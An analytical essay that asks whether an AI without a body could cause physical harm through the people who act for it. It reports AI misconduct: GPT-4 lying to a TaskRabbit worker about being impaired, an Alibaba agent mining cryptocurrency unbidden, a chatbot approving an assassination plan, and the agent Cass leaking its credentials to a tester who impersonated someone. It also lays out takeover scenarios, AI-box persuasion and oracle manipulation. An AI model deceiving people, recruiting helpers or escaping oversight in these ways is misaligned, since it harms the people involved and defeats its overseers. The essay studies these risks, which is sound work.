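# Can an AI without a body cause physical harm through the people and companies that act for it?

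## What it means for people to act for an AI

Human-mediated harm is physical harm that results from a person's act and is partly caused by the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a technician might wreck a boiler by using a setting that an AI program recommended, or a courier might deliver something dangerous for a customer, not knowing that the customer is an AI system. Some people argue that an AI system confined to computers cannot do serious physical harm because it has no body. The usual reply is that it can act through people by hiring them, advising them, directing them through a company or winning them over.

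Whether that reply succeeds depends a good deal on what we mean by "an AI" and by "acting for" it, since both expressions have several meanings.

### Thinking, acting through computers, acting on the physical world

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text or images and produce text. We can call it thinking when such a program solves an equation or plans a journey, without settling whether anything in the machine resembles human thought. Acting through computers is a further ability. In an example from Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, and an AI agent can also book the ticket. Carrying the traveller's suitcase down the platform would require the ability to act on the physical world.

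An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or payments. An oracle AI, by contrast, only answers questions, as *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines it. According to *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), an oracle becomes agentic if it gains either control over how it pursues a goal or access to an environment. Control includes splitting up the task, checking partial results and deciding when to stop. An environment can be a set of files, a database or the web. Many deployed systems have both this control and this access.

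Whether an AI is an agent depends on the whole set-up, so the same model can be an oracle in one product and an agent in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the set-up as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, credentials and limits), E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. A model's authority need not match its ability, since a weak model may hold powerful credentials and a very able one may have no authority to act.

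*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes digital agents from physical agents by what they change. A digital agent acts mainly on information, while a physical agent perceives physical conditions, acts on them through a body with sensors and motors, and adjusts its behaviour to what happens. Physical agency, in this sense, is the ability to act on the physical world directly, without a person doing the act.

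The AI agents of 2026 can act through computers but mostly lack physical agency. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected the model Claude Opus 4.7 to a robot dog. The model completed four programming tasks in under ten minutes, while the faster of two human teams had taken about three hours the year before. But it could not control the dog well enough to nudge a beach ball home. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reported a similar result in late 2026 from a test of nine leading models on a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

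An AI agent in a well-equipped laboratory already has some physical agency, within the limits of the devices in the room. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a limited preview of a common standard that lets agents run microscopes, robotic arms and other laboratory and factory equipment. Human experts still had to help. At the biotechnology firm Genentech, for example, researchers had to guide the model to recognise that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures and not software bugs.

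A system without a body can still affect the world. Zhu and Cai point out that sending a message or cancelling a booking changes other people's circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists a robotic body as one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. The usual technical definition of an agent also allows for action without a body. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) requires an agent to have some means of acting, "physical or epistemic". Epistemic actions act on what others know or believe.

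### People as effectors

An effector is whatever carries out a system's decisions in the physical world, such as a robot arm, a computer-controlled valve or a person. Krook observes that an agent that hires a person can use all of that person's abilities, such as driving a car or meeting someone face to face. It can also use the person's senses, since the person can report whether food smells bad before delivering it. A physical agent needs feedback from the effects of its actions, and a person with a phone camera can supply it. Together, the agent and the person can therefore do much of what *Physical AI* requires of a physical agent, although the AI itself still has no physical agency.

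The comparison with a robot arm fails in one important way, because a person can misunderstand an instruction or refuse to follow it, while a working arm simply moves when it receives a command.

People who act for an AI also differ in whether they understand the harmful purpose their act serves. Those who do are knowing participants, and the rest are unwitting. Krook describes how an AI agent might use unwitting participants by splitting a violent plan into legal, unremarkable errands and giving each one to a different tasker (a person who takes on single jobs, usually through an online platform). Criminal law has long used the term "innocent agent" for someone who is used to commit a crime without knowing it. Krook cites the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted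 the husband of murder but not the wife.

People who suspect something but prefer not to ask fall between the two groups. Krook thinks the law might treat this wilful ignorance as a guilty state of mind. To trace how harm comes about, it is probably best to treat knowledge as a matter of degree and ask what the person could have noticed.

### Whose aim it is

People can act on an AI's behalf in three quite different senses. What separates them is where the aim comes from.

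An AI may use people to pursue an aim. To pursue an aim here means to select actions by how well they serve some result, which need not involve feelings or consciousness. The aim may be a user's. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tricks an agent into helping with a bank robbery, and the agent hires people to rent and drive the van. If nobody intended the aim, the AI is misaligned, meaning that its effective aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money and returns to find a working pyramid scheme, with hired people running the company and holding weekly meetings.

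That story is invented. Krook also gives a real example of misaligned behaviour, in which an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency during its training without any instruction to do so in its task prompts. The agent needed no human help, so the case is evidence that systems can depart from their instructions, but it doesn't show whether one could get people to carry out a plan.

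People may also serve an AI, or what they take to be its wishes, when the AI has no goals. The nearest case in Krook's paper is Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness who had created a companion on the chatbot app Replika. In December 2021 he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He got into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow before he was arrested, and by Krook's account the judge cited the chatbot's encouragement as one reason for the crime. The case fits only partly, because the purpose was Chail's own and the chatbot approved of it. Still, the chatbot did not need a plan to encourage him, so a search for hidden aims in such a system would find none and miss the danger.

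Lastly, a company may use AI output for its own ends. Suppose a haulage firm uses software to draw up its drivers' schedules, the schedules leave no time for rest, and an exhausted driver crashes. This is human-mediated harm, because people acted on an AI's output and someone was hurt, but it is a familiar kind. The firm chose the aim of moving goods cheaply, it had authority over the drivers, and its managers could have read the schedules. The managers misused the software if they knew about the missing rest and went ahead, and were negligent if they never looked. A consultant's bad report could have led to the same crash. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can produce dangerous outcomes without a malicious individual or a misaligned AI, because choices that look reasonable to each department can combine badly.

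The familiar description holds as long as somebody at the firm is really deciding. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, so they may formally approve a decision without really making it. Sienicki and Sienicki say approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. According to Zhu and Cai, approval fails in practice when requests come too often, are too technical to follow, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and people fall into the habit of agreeing. They say that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the request only notifies people and no longer gives them control.

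Suppose every approval at the haulage firm has become like this, so that the output settles what the drivers do. That alone does not make the drivers the instruments of an AI. If the program has no aim, it produces unchecked mistakes, and the result is still negligence, though more serious. The case changes if the outputs consistently favour a result that nobody at the firm chose. For example, a scheduling agent with a target for punctual deliveries, and no mention of rest in its instructions, might cut the drivers' breaks week after week because doing so improves its score. The system then has an effective aim that differs from what the firm intended, and employees are carrying it out.

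The two cases can look identical from the outside, because a manager presses a button marked "approve" in both. Telling them apart requires knowing whether anyone checks the output and whether its errors lean in one direction, and a firm that has stopped checking will struggle to know either. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish similarly between harm that an AI's own decisions drive, harm that AI enables a person to do, and harm that comes from the arrangement of people, institutions and machines. They warn that these categories overlap.

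### One package, five steps

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes jobs posted on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. One post was for a harmless errand, picking up a registered package from a downtown post office. The post is real, but the steps that follow illustrate how such a job would ordinarily run.

1. Output: the agent produces a request that gives the task, the place and the pay. At this stage there is only text on a server.
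2. Recipient: a tasker looking for work reads it.
3. Decision: the tasker considers the money, the distance and perhaps the oddness of the customer, and accepts.
4. Act: the tasker goes to the post office, signs for the package and carries it out of the door.
5. Effect: the package is in a new place and in different hands.

The AI contributes only its output. The tasker then performs the act, which is the only step that requires a body. Harm done through a person differs from harm done through a robot arm because the tasker decides to act, whereas the arm would move on command with no decision in between.

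The errand's effect depends on what is in the package, which the tasker may have no way of knowing. Mailing a book is a small convenience, while mailing a stolen passport helps with a crime, yet the request, the decision and the walk to the post office may be exactly the same in both cases. Anyone who judges the errand only from the text of the post has the same difficulty.

Real chains are also more complicated than the list. The clerk at the counter is a recipient too, and must decide whether the tasker's papers are in order. Usually a person gave the agent its job. A chain can also start without an agent. When an oracle AI answers a question about how to set a machine, the recipient is whoever asked, and the remaining steps are the same.

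### Four routes to a person's decision

There are four main reasons a recipient might agree to an AI's request, and each is a way for the AI's output to lead to a physical act. A person could deliver the same package for any of the four.

An AI can pay a stranger to fetch an object. It can also work through a company's chain of command, where a mailroom employee fetches the object because the task is on the day's list, which has, or seems to have, a manager's authority behind it. It can persuade or pressure someone, who then fetches the object as a favour to a chatbot they have grown fond of, or because a message threatens to reveal a secret if they don't. Someone may also do it out of shared conviction, without pay or threat, because they believe in a cause they think the AI serves.

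The routes can mix, since an employee may also be a believer and a hired stranger may need some persuading. They differ in how much the person has to know. A tasker or a mailroom employee can help carry out a harmful plan without suspecting that one exists. Someone who acts from conviction must at least know the cause, but may not know what is in the package. The routes also differ in whether the AI must have an aim. An agent that hires people step by step towards a result has one, but believers can act for a system that has never sent them a request.

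## The argument that an AI without a body can still cause physical harm

The argument that an AI can cause physical harm through people who act for it has five premises, and critics often accept most of them.

1. A capable AI can communicate with people.
2. People can perform any physical act that its plan requires.
3. Enough people will act for it, because it can pay, deceive, direct or convince them.
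4. Nobody will stop them in time.
5. The AI has an aim whose pursuit does harm, either because someone gave it that aim or because it is misaligned.

If all five hold, people will do physical harm on behalf of an AI that has no body.

The premise about communication is nearly certain, since chatbots already talk with strangers all day. The premise about physical acts is almost as certain, because people built and run every factory, laboratory and army. But this second premise is about what humanity can do as a whole. Almost anyone can collect a package, while few people can fly an airliner, so an AI whose plan needs a pilot still has to find one who is willing.

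The dispute is about whether enough people will act, whether anyone will stop them, and whether the AI has a harmful aim. The argument is much more plausible for small harms than for large ones. One technician who trusts a bad setting can wreck a boiler before anyone can step in. Overthrowing a government would take thousands of people many months, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. A reader can consistently accept the argument for single accidents and crimes but reject it for the conquest of the world.

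The premise about the aim also combines two claims: that somebody will give some AI a harmful aim, and that an AI will acquire one that nobody gave it. The first is almost certain, because people already want to rob banks and will use whatever helps, but the second is much less certain. The modest conclusion that an AI without a body can cause physical harm requires only the first.

### One gatekeeper or an army of allies

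In early versions of the argument, the AI had to persuade only one person. Some people proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on AI risk, thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk someone into releasing it, and in 2002 he tried the idea out in a game. One player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper, who alone can let the AI "out of the box". They type to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI twice, for stakes of $10 and $20, against people who doubted that anything it said could persuade them, and both let him out.

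In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes three more games, against people who had offered thousands of dollars as stakes. He won the first and lost the other two.

Three wins in five games suggest that a determined talker can sometimes persuade a person who has resolved not to give in. It is hard to conclude much more from them. The players keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what worked. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, explained that readers of a transcript would only say that they would not have been convinced. The gatekeepers with substantial money at stake held out more often, which counts against the argument, since a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose. With so few games, that difference may be chance, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

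Some of the game's rules also make it harder for the AI player than real life would be, and others make it easier. Under the protocol Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the AI player may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life, and tricking the gatekeeper does not count as a win. A real AI could try bribes, threats and tricks. Yudkowsky adds that where security is lax, it might only have to persuade a night janitor with a phone. The gatekeeper may not consult friends, and if they ask for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. A comment under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game that the AI player lost, points out that someone guarding a real AI could sleep on its arguments and ask other people about them. A laboratory could also require several people to agree before letting the AI out, a variant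 that Yudkowsky suggested for future games.

Yudkowsky (2006) opens a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. That warning seems fair when applied to gatekeepers who are sure they would hold out, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure they would give in.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box*, generalises from these games to any oracle. Engineers can deny an oracle every physical means of acting, but somebody has to read its answers, and that person becomes the weak point. The paper adds that an oracle operating in full view might become so important to the economy that people no longer dare to switch it off. It still recommends confinement, because this closes every way out except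 persuasion.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that can do more than persuade, according to the summary in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. With its "cognitive superpowers", this AI can manipulate people, break into software across the world and make a fortune for itself or its human allies. It also plans well enough to avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop. Giving the AI this last ability assumes that nobody will intervene, which is the premise a critic doubts.

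*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) looks at what small groups of people have achieved without such powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire. He took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons explain only part of these successes, and that the invaders were also more practised at strategy and diplomacy. He suggests picturing a future conflict as "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

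Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. He first accepted this as a limit on his claim, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His third case supports him, since plague played no part when Afonso's small Portuguese forces seized ports around the Indian Ocean.

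A more serious problem seems to be that Cortés had armed men and cannons with him, while an AI without a body has no soldiers until people supply them. Kokotajlo also allows that the Spaniards' claim to represent a large state may have helped them get a hearing. Cortés's allies were also unreliable, and some left after joining him. But his use of existing hostility probably does carry over to an AI, because an outsider has much less persuading to do when people are already eager to fight each other.

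Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person can do from a computer, and no more. Using an earlier estimate of computing costs, he calculates that whoever trained such a system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. In his scenario, the copies win human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later, and give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The allies then rent servers and buy land in their own names. He calls these sites "AI headquarters" and points out that authorities would struggle to notice them because on paper they would be ordinary human property.

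This argument adds a reason why nobody would intervene that does not depend on the AI being brilliant. Police have no grounds to raid a building just because its registered owner uses it as a data centre. But the copies cannot sign a lease, so even a hundred million of them depend on the few people whose names are on the paperwork, any of whom could change their mind.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point again in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with access to users or the internet could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people, much as some crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. They also mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people, and one that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween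 parade that did not exist.

The parade shows only that false text can send a crowd somewhere it was happy to go. The comparison with a crime boss giving orders from prison is weaker than it looks, because the boss usually built his organisation before his arrest, and the people outside know and fear him. An AI would have to build its organisation without ever having been able to act in person.

In these versions of the argument, a more capable AI needs fewer human helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Recruitment would then be easy, but the argument would depend on what a superintelligence could design, which nobody can test at present. Karnofsky and Kokotajlo assume abilities closer to human ones, which is easier to believe, but their scenarios need many more helpers, who must stay loyal and unnoticed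 for longer. A critic who answers one version has therefore not answered the other. Nor can a defender combine the two assistants from the first version with the modest abilities from the second, because an AI with modest abilities would need more help.

### Where a harmful aim would come from

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems, for some odd reason, try to overthrow humanity, and argues only that they could succeed. He thinks anyone who accepts this should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried.

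In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines future AI as a country of 50 million geniuses who think far faster than people and act only through computers. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the best counterargument is that its citizens have no bodies. He replies that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He considers what the AI would choose to do much more important than its lack of a body.

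His observation about strangers is true and is the clearest support in his essay for the idea that an AI could act through people, but it is only one sentence long. Most of the work people do for strangers happens inside firms and states, which have ways of checking who gives the orders. An AI could exploit these arrangements or be blocked by their checks, and we can't tell which from his observation.

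Amodei moves on quickly because he thinks the key question is whether AI systems would choose to do any of this. He rejects the claim that training must produce systems that seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for a proof, and in his experience AI behaviour is too messy for such predictions. He finds a more moderate argument plausible. Developers have seen many strange and unwanted behaviours in AI systems, arising for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will probably be coherent and persistent, and some of those may be destructive. Harmful aims are therefore possible, but it doesn't follow that they are inevitable or even probable.

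Karnofsky gives a good reason to study the problem, since a disaster can deserve study even if it is unlikely. But showing that AI systems could overthrow humanity does not show that they would try. Sienicki and Sienicki keep these questions separate throughout their October 2026 framework, which requires each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe to have its own evidence.

However, an AI's aim can be harmful without looking harmful. For example, an AI that pursues only accurate answers can do a great deal of damage if people believe it.

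### An oracle and a bank

Suppose a financial regulator asks an oracle AI whether a bank will fail within a month, and publishes the answer. The oracle can reply only "fail" or "sound". If it replies "fail", frightened depositors withdraw their money, which makes the chance of failure 95%. If it replies "sound", depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. These numbers are invented.

| Published answer | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the answer is right |
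|---|---|---|
| "fail" | 95% | 95% |
| "sound" | 10% | 90% |

If training rewards the oracle for being right, it is rewarded more for answering "fail" than "sound". Across 100 such banks, answering "fail" is correct five more times and causes 85 more banks to fail.

Let *f* be the chance of failure after the answer "fail", and *s* the chance of failure after the answer "sound". "Fail" is right with probability *f*, and "sound" is right with probability 1 − *s*. The oracle is therefore more likely to be right with "fail" whenever *f* + *s* is greater than 1. Here the sum is 1.05. If depositors were a little calmer, so that a run made failure only 85% likely, the sum would be 0.95 and the oracle would answer "sound".

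Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem. A common method penalises a forecaster by the square of the error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. This is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. But suppose that publishing a forecast of 95% sets off the run and gives the bank a 95% chance of failing, while publishing 10% sets off no run and leaves the chance at 10%. Both forecasts are then honest, so the rule's incentive for honesty doesn't exclude either one. The expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the second, so the oracle still does better by forecasting the disaster.

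The oracle does not need a plan against the bank. If training repeats such questions many times, answering "fail" earns more reward, whether or not anything in the system represents what a depositor is. The oracle also does not have to persuade the depositors, who each act sensibly because money in a collapsing bank may be lost. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing a random sample of an oracle's answers. This is good practice in general, but an auditor who checked these answers for accuracy would find them right 95% of the time and notice little wrong.

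A bank failure is a financial harm, but a prediction that causes what it predicts can also do physical harm. If people ask an AI whether their town's pharmacies will run out of insulin and it answers yes, worried people stock up, the shelves empty, and a patient who arrives too late goes without insulin.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy that they call the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows.

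1. The oracle produces its answer.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic process waits to see what happens in the world, scores the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.

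The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing from the effects of their reading it. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer.

If the bank has a 10% chance of failing when the regulator publishes nothing, "sound" is right in 90% of those cases and "fail" in 10%. The oracle therefore answers "sound", and no run on the bank starts.

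This elegant solution removes the oracle's reward for causing a run, but depositors can still read its answer and react to it. Suppose a second bank is in real trouble and has a 60% chance of failing if the regulator says nothing. The counterfactual oracle correctly answers "fail". The regulator publishes this, the depositors run, and the chance of failure rises to 95%. In 100 cases like this one, 35 more banks fail because the regulator published the answer, even though the oracle had no reward for slanting it.

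The forecasts also predict what would happen if nobody saw them, and publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and the published forecast was 6, it made 7.8. The network's errors fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

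The design also limits which questions people can ask. The automatic process must be able to score the answer without help, and the design fails if the oracle can manipulate that process. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. Users also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is erased. The first oracle's best answer would then have to account for people reading the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to exclude.

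Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that must choose from a short list of safe answers, so that it can't write a message persuading someone to release it. But short answers can still cause harm, as a single word did in the bank example. They advise against asking such an oracle any question where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing in advance which questions are of this kind.

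### Influence, delay and normal technology

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI's effective power depends on its cognitive ability together with its autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with other systems, and the surrounding institutions and controls. Intelligence alone would therefore not be enough for an AI to get people to do whatever it liked, and a highly intelligent system with no money, no account and no readers would achieve very little. They write effective power as a function, P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η), but give it no numbers or particular form, so it serves as a list of factors to examine.

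As an objection to any inference from intelligence alone, this seems to me decisive.

This objection is weaker against an argument that also considers access, because people voluntarily give AI systems resources and authority. Companies give AI agents payment details and passwords because the agents are of little use without them. The oracle in the bank example had no resources, but its readers trusted it.

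Physical work is also slow, and it often goes wrong. Hired people get lost, deliveries arrive broken, and protein samples foam. An AI learns about a failure only if a sensor or an honest helper reports it. When Amodei defines powerful AI, he grants that the response time of the physical world may limit it. An AI that plans in seconds still has to wait for concrete to set, and every delay gives other people time to notice what it is doing.

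But time helps only if there is something suspicious to see, and Karnofsky's registered data centre would look much the same after three years as after three weeks. Switching off the AI may also come too late. Sienicki and Sienicki note that once people have acted on an output, stopping its source can prevent further damage but doesn't undo the earlier consequences. In a fragile enough system, a single act might start a chain of failures that continues without any AI. They add that anyone who claims this must say which act, how the failures would spread and which barriers would fail. On balance, slowness is a strong objection to long and novel projects but a weak one to a plan of a few familiar errands.

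In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. They expect it to change society over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it, with people remaining in control. If they are right, people will have time to learn how AI systems fail and to build safeguards, and the premise that nobody intervenes will usually be false for anything large.

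History gives this view some support. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators. They reply that these cases show that institutions can improve, but leave open whether they will do so quickly enough in a given case. Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would save us, because people in revolutions start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Karnofsky's argument is unlikely to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, since it assumes a population of AI systems waiting to revolt, which they find implausible.

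Even if their view is entirely right, an AI could still cause harm through people. Normal technologies regularly injure people through organisations, as the haulage firm's software did. Their view does cast doubt on the inference from such cases to an AI that takes over a country.

### Does the danger lie in the people?

A last objection is that the AI is irrelevant. A bomb in a courier's bag is dangerous because somebody wanted to kill, and a bank run happens because depositors are frightened. If people carry out all the acts and have all the motives, we should worry about them rather than the AI.

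One way to test this is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI. In the bank example, using the invented numbers, 95 of every 100 banks fail after the AI answers "fail". Of those 95, 10 would have failed anyway and 85 would not. The depositors and their fears are the same in both cases and only the answer differs, so their fears cannot be the whole explanation.

Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Jaswant Singh Chail might still have set out to kill the Queen without his chatbot's approval, or he might have lost his nerve. To find out how much such approval matters, researchers have to compare many people who received it with similar people who did not, so experiments on persuasion are relevant to this objection.

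The test also requires us to say what would have taken the AI's place, because the result can depend on it. If the haulage firm would otherwise have relied on a careless consultant, the software may have made no difference to the crash. But if the firm would have kept a planner who knew the drivers, she might have noticed that they had no time to sleep and prevented the crash.

The answer can also be a matter of degree. A man who uses an agent to organise a bank robbery presumably wanted to rob banks before he used it. Without the agent, he might have found a driver himself a month later, or he might never have dared to ask anyone. The AI may change how likely the robbery is, how soon it happens or how many he can organise, without changing his wish to rob banks.

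An AI that relies on people to act for it can be compared to Cortés, who could not have conquered the Aztec empire without local allies. Those allies had resented Aztec rule before he arrived, but their resentment had not brought down the empire. His dependence on them does not mean he was unimportant to its fall.

Whether an AI helped cause a harm is a separate question from who is to blame for it. A knowing accomplice is still guilty even if an AI proposed the crime and nothing would have happened without the AI. An unwitting courier may be blameless even though the plan depended on him. Much of the objection's appeal comes from confusing the two questions, as if finding a guilty person showed that nothing else had contributed to the harm.

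An AI that can act only through people achieves nothing if they don't respond, so changing what people do can prevent harm. A government that guarantees deposits, for example, gives depositors much less reason to run. But the regulator could also have prevented the run on the first bank without any depositor having to behave differently, by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

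## Hiring people to carry out tasks

Paying strangers is the most direct way for an AI agent to get physical work done, because they can work for the money without liking the agent, sharing its aims or belonging to the same company. Online labour platforms already let customers hire workers they never meet, and a worker may not notice that the customer is a program.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

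The episode is good evidence that a model may deceive a worker who asks an awkward question, because GPT-4 lied after reasoning in writing that it should not reveal what it was. People often cite the episode as proof that an AI can also hire someone, but it provides little evidence that GPT-4 could have arranged the job alone. The model could not use the website unaided, so a researcher operated it on the model's behalf. The worker did nothing physical.

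Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in February 2026. Programs can use the site directly, which reduces the need for such a helper.

### From a bank card to a payment

An agent needs money and an account before it can hire anyone. Krook notes that the user has to hand over card details or a login. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an agent with such access. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass a payment card, email and social media accounts for about two weeks. They asked it to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but failed to get past the checks that block automated buyers, and the attempt ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs.

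Cass was no better at earning money. It designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry's team then told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by nine in the morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the Science Museum in London, but sold nothing. An agent that can't earn money depends on whoever funds it, who can cancel the card.

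Cass also failed to protect its passwords. Fry messaged it from another phone number as "George", a man the team had told it not to share anything sensitive with. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its usernames, passwords and access keys, and then posted them on a public website. This is one experiment with one agent, and others may be more careful, but an agent with a hiring budget is a target for anyone who can deceive it.

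Posting a task is the step that software does best. Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that a developer first connects the agent to RentAHuman. The connection uses either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, or an ordinary programming interface. The agent can then search a directory of people by location and hourly rate and message one of them, or post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for applicants.

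*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 came through the channels meant for software. One account had posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is faster than most people can write a job advertisement.

Some listings gave 127.0.0.1 as the place to send results, an address that every computer uses for itself. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign of automation. A worker who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own machine, and apparently nobody had read the listings closely enough to notice.

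It is easy to find applicants (the typical listing in this sample had 29) but harder to choose among them, because a profile with a location and a rate is little help in predicting who will turn up. RentAHuman customers can pick a worker themselves or let their agent choose. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, some jobs attracted several applicants but remained undone.

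The chosen worker then needs instructions, but supplies most of the intelligence needed to carry them out. In one listing that Krook quotes, the task was to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona, at exactly 19:30, with a cold Pepsi. The listing included the place, the time and the object, which is as much as most customers would give, but no instructions for what to do if David was late or the shop had only Coke. A worker can settle such things without asking, but only if the purpose of the errand is obvious.

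Taskers usually prove that they have finished by sending a photograph that carries a time or a location. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Excluding promotional posts and the like left 779 listings that advertised a task, of which 37.1% asked for a photograph and 30.9% for proof of the worker's identity. An agent that receives a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep can't go and check whether it was the right parcel or whether somebody took it a minute later.

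The site holds the customer's money in escrow, where neither side can touch it during the job, and releases it once the customer or the agent approves the proof. Payments have gone wrong. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a $270 job in which a diver filmed a lobster's return to the sea for a bot called Klawfman. The bot announced that the money had left escrow, but the diver complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The bot's operators said they had sent the money and suggested a fault at RentAHuman, which "barely works for human users". Becher reports that the founders were fixing payment errors by hand.

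One of the February study's two researchers also tried a job. He followed an Instagram page, as the listing asked, and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers collect the work from applicants and then close the listing. As evidence, they note that 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had not filled any places. But customers may also have closed listings they no longer needed, so the figure doesn't show how common the trick is.

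### How much work gets done

RentAHuman has attracted far more workers than jobs. In the site's first days, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents. By early December 2026, RentAHuman claimed over 787,000 profiles on its homepage but did not say how many jobs had been finished.

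| Date in 2026 | Profiles claimed | Evidence of work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 81,000 | about 80 active agents | The News International |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings, 37 marked completed | Mehta and Deshkumar |
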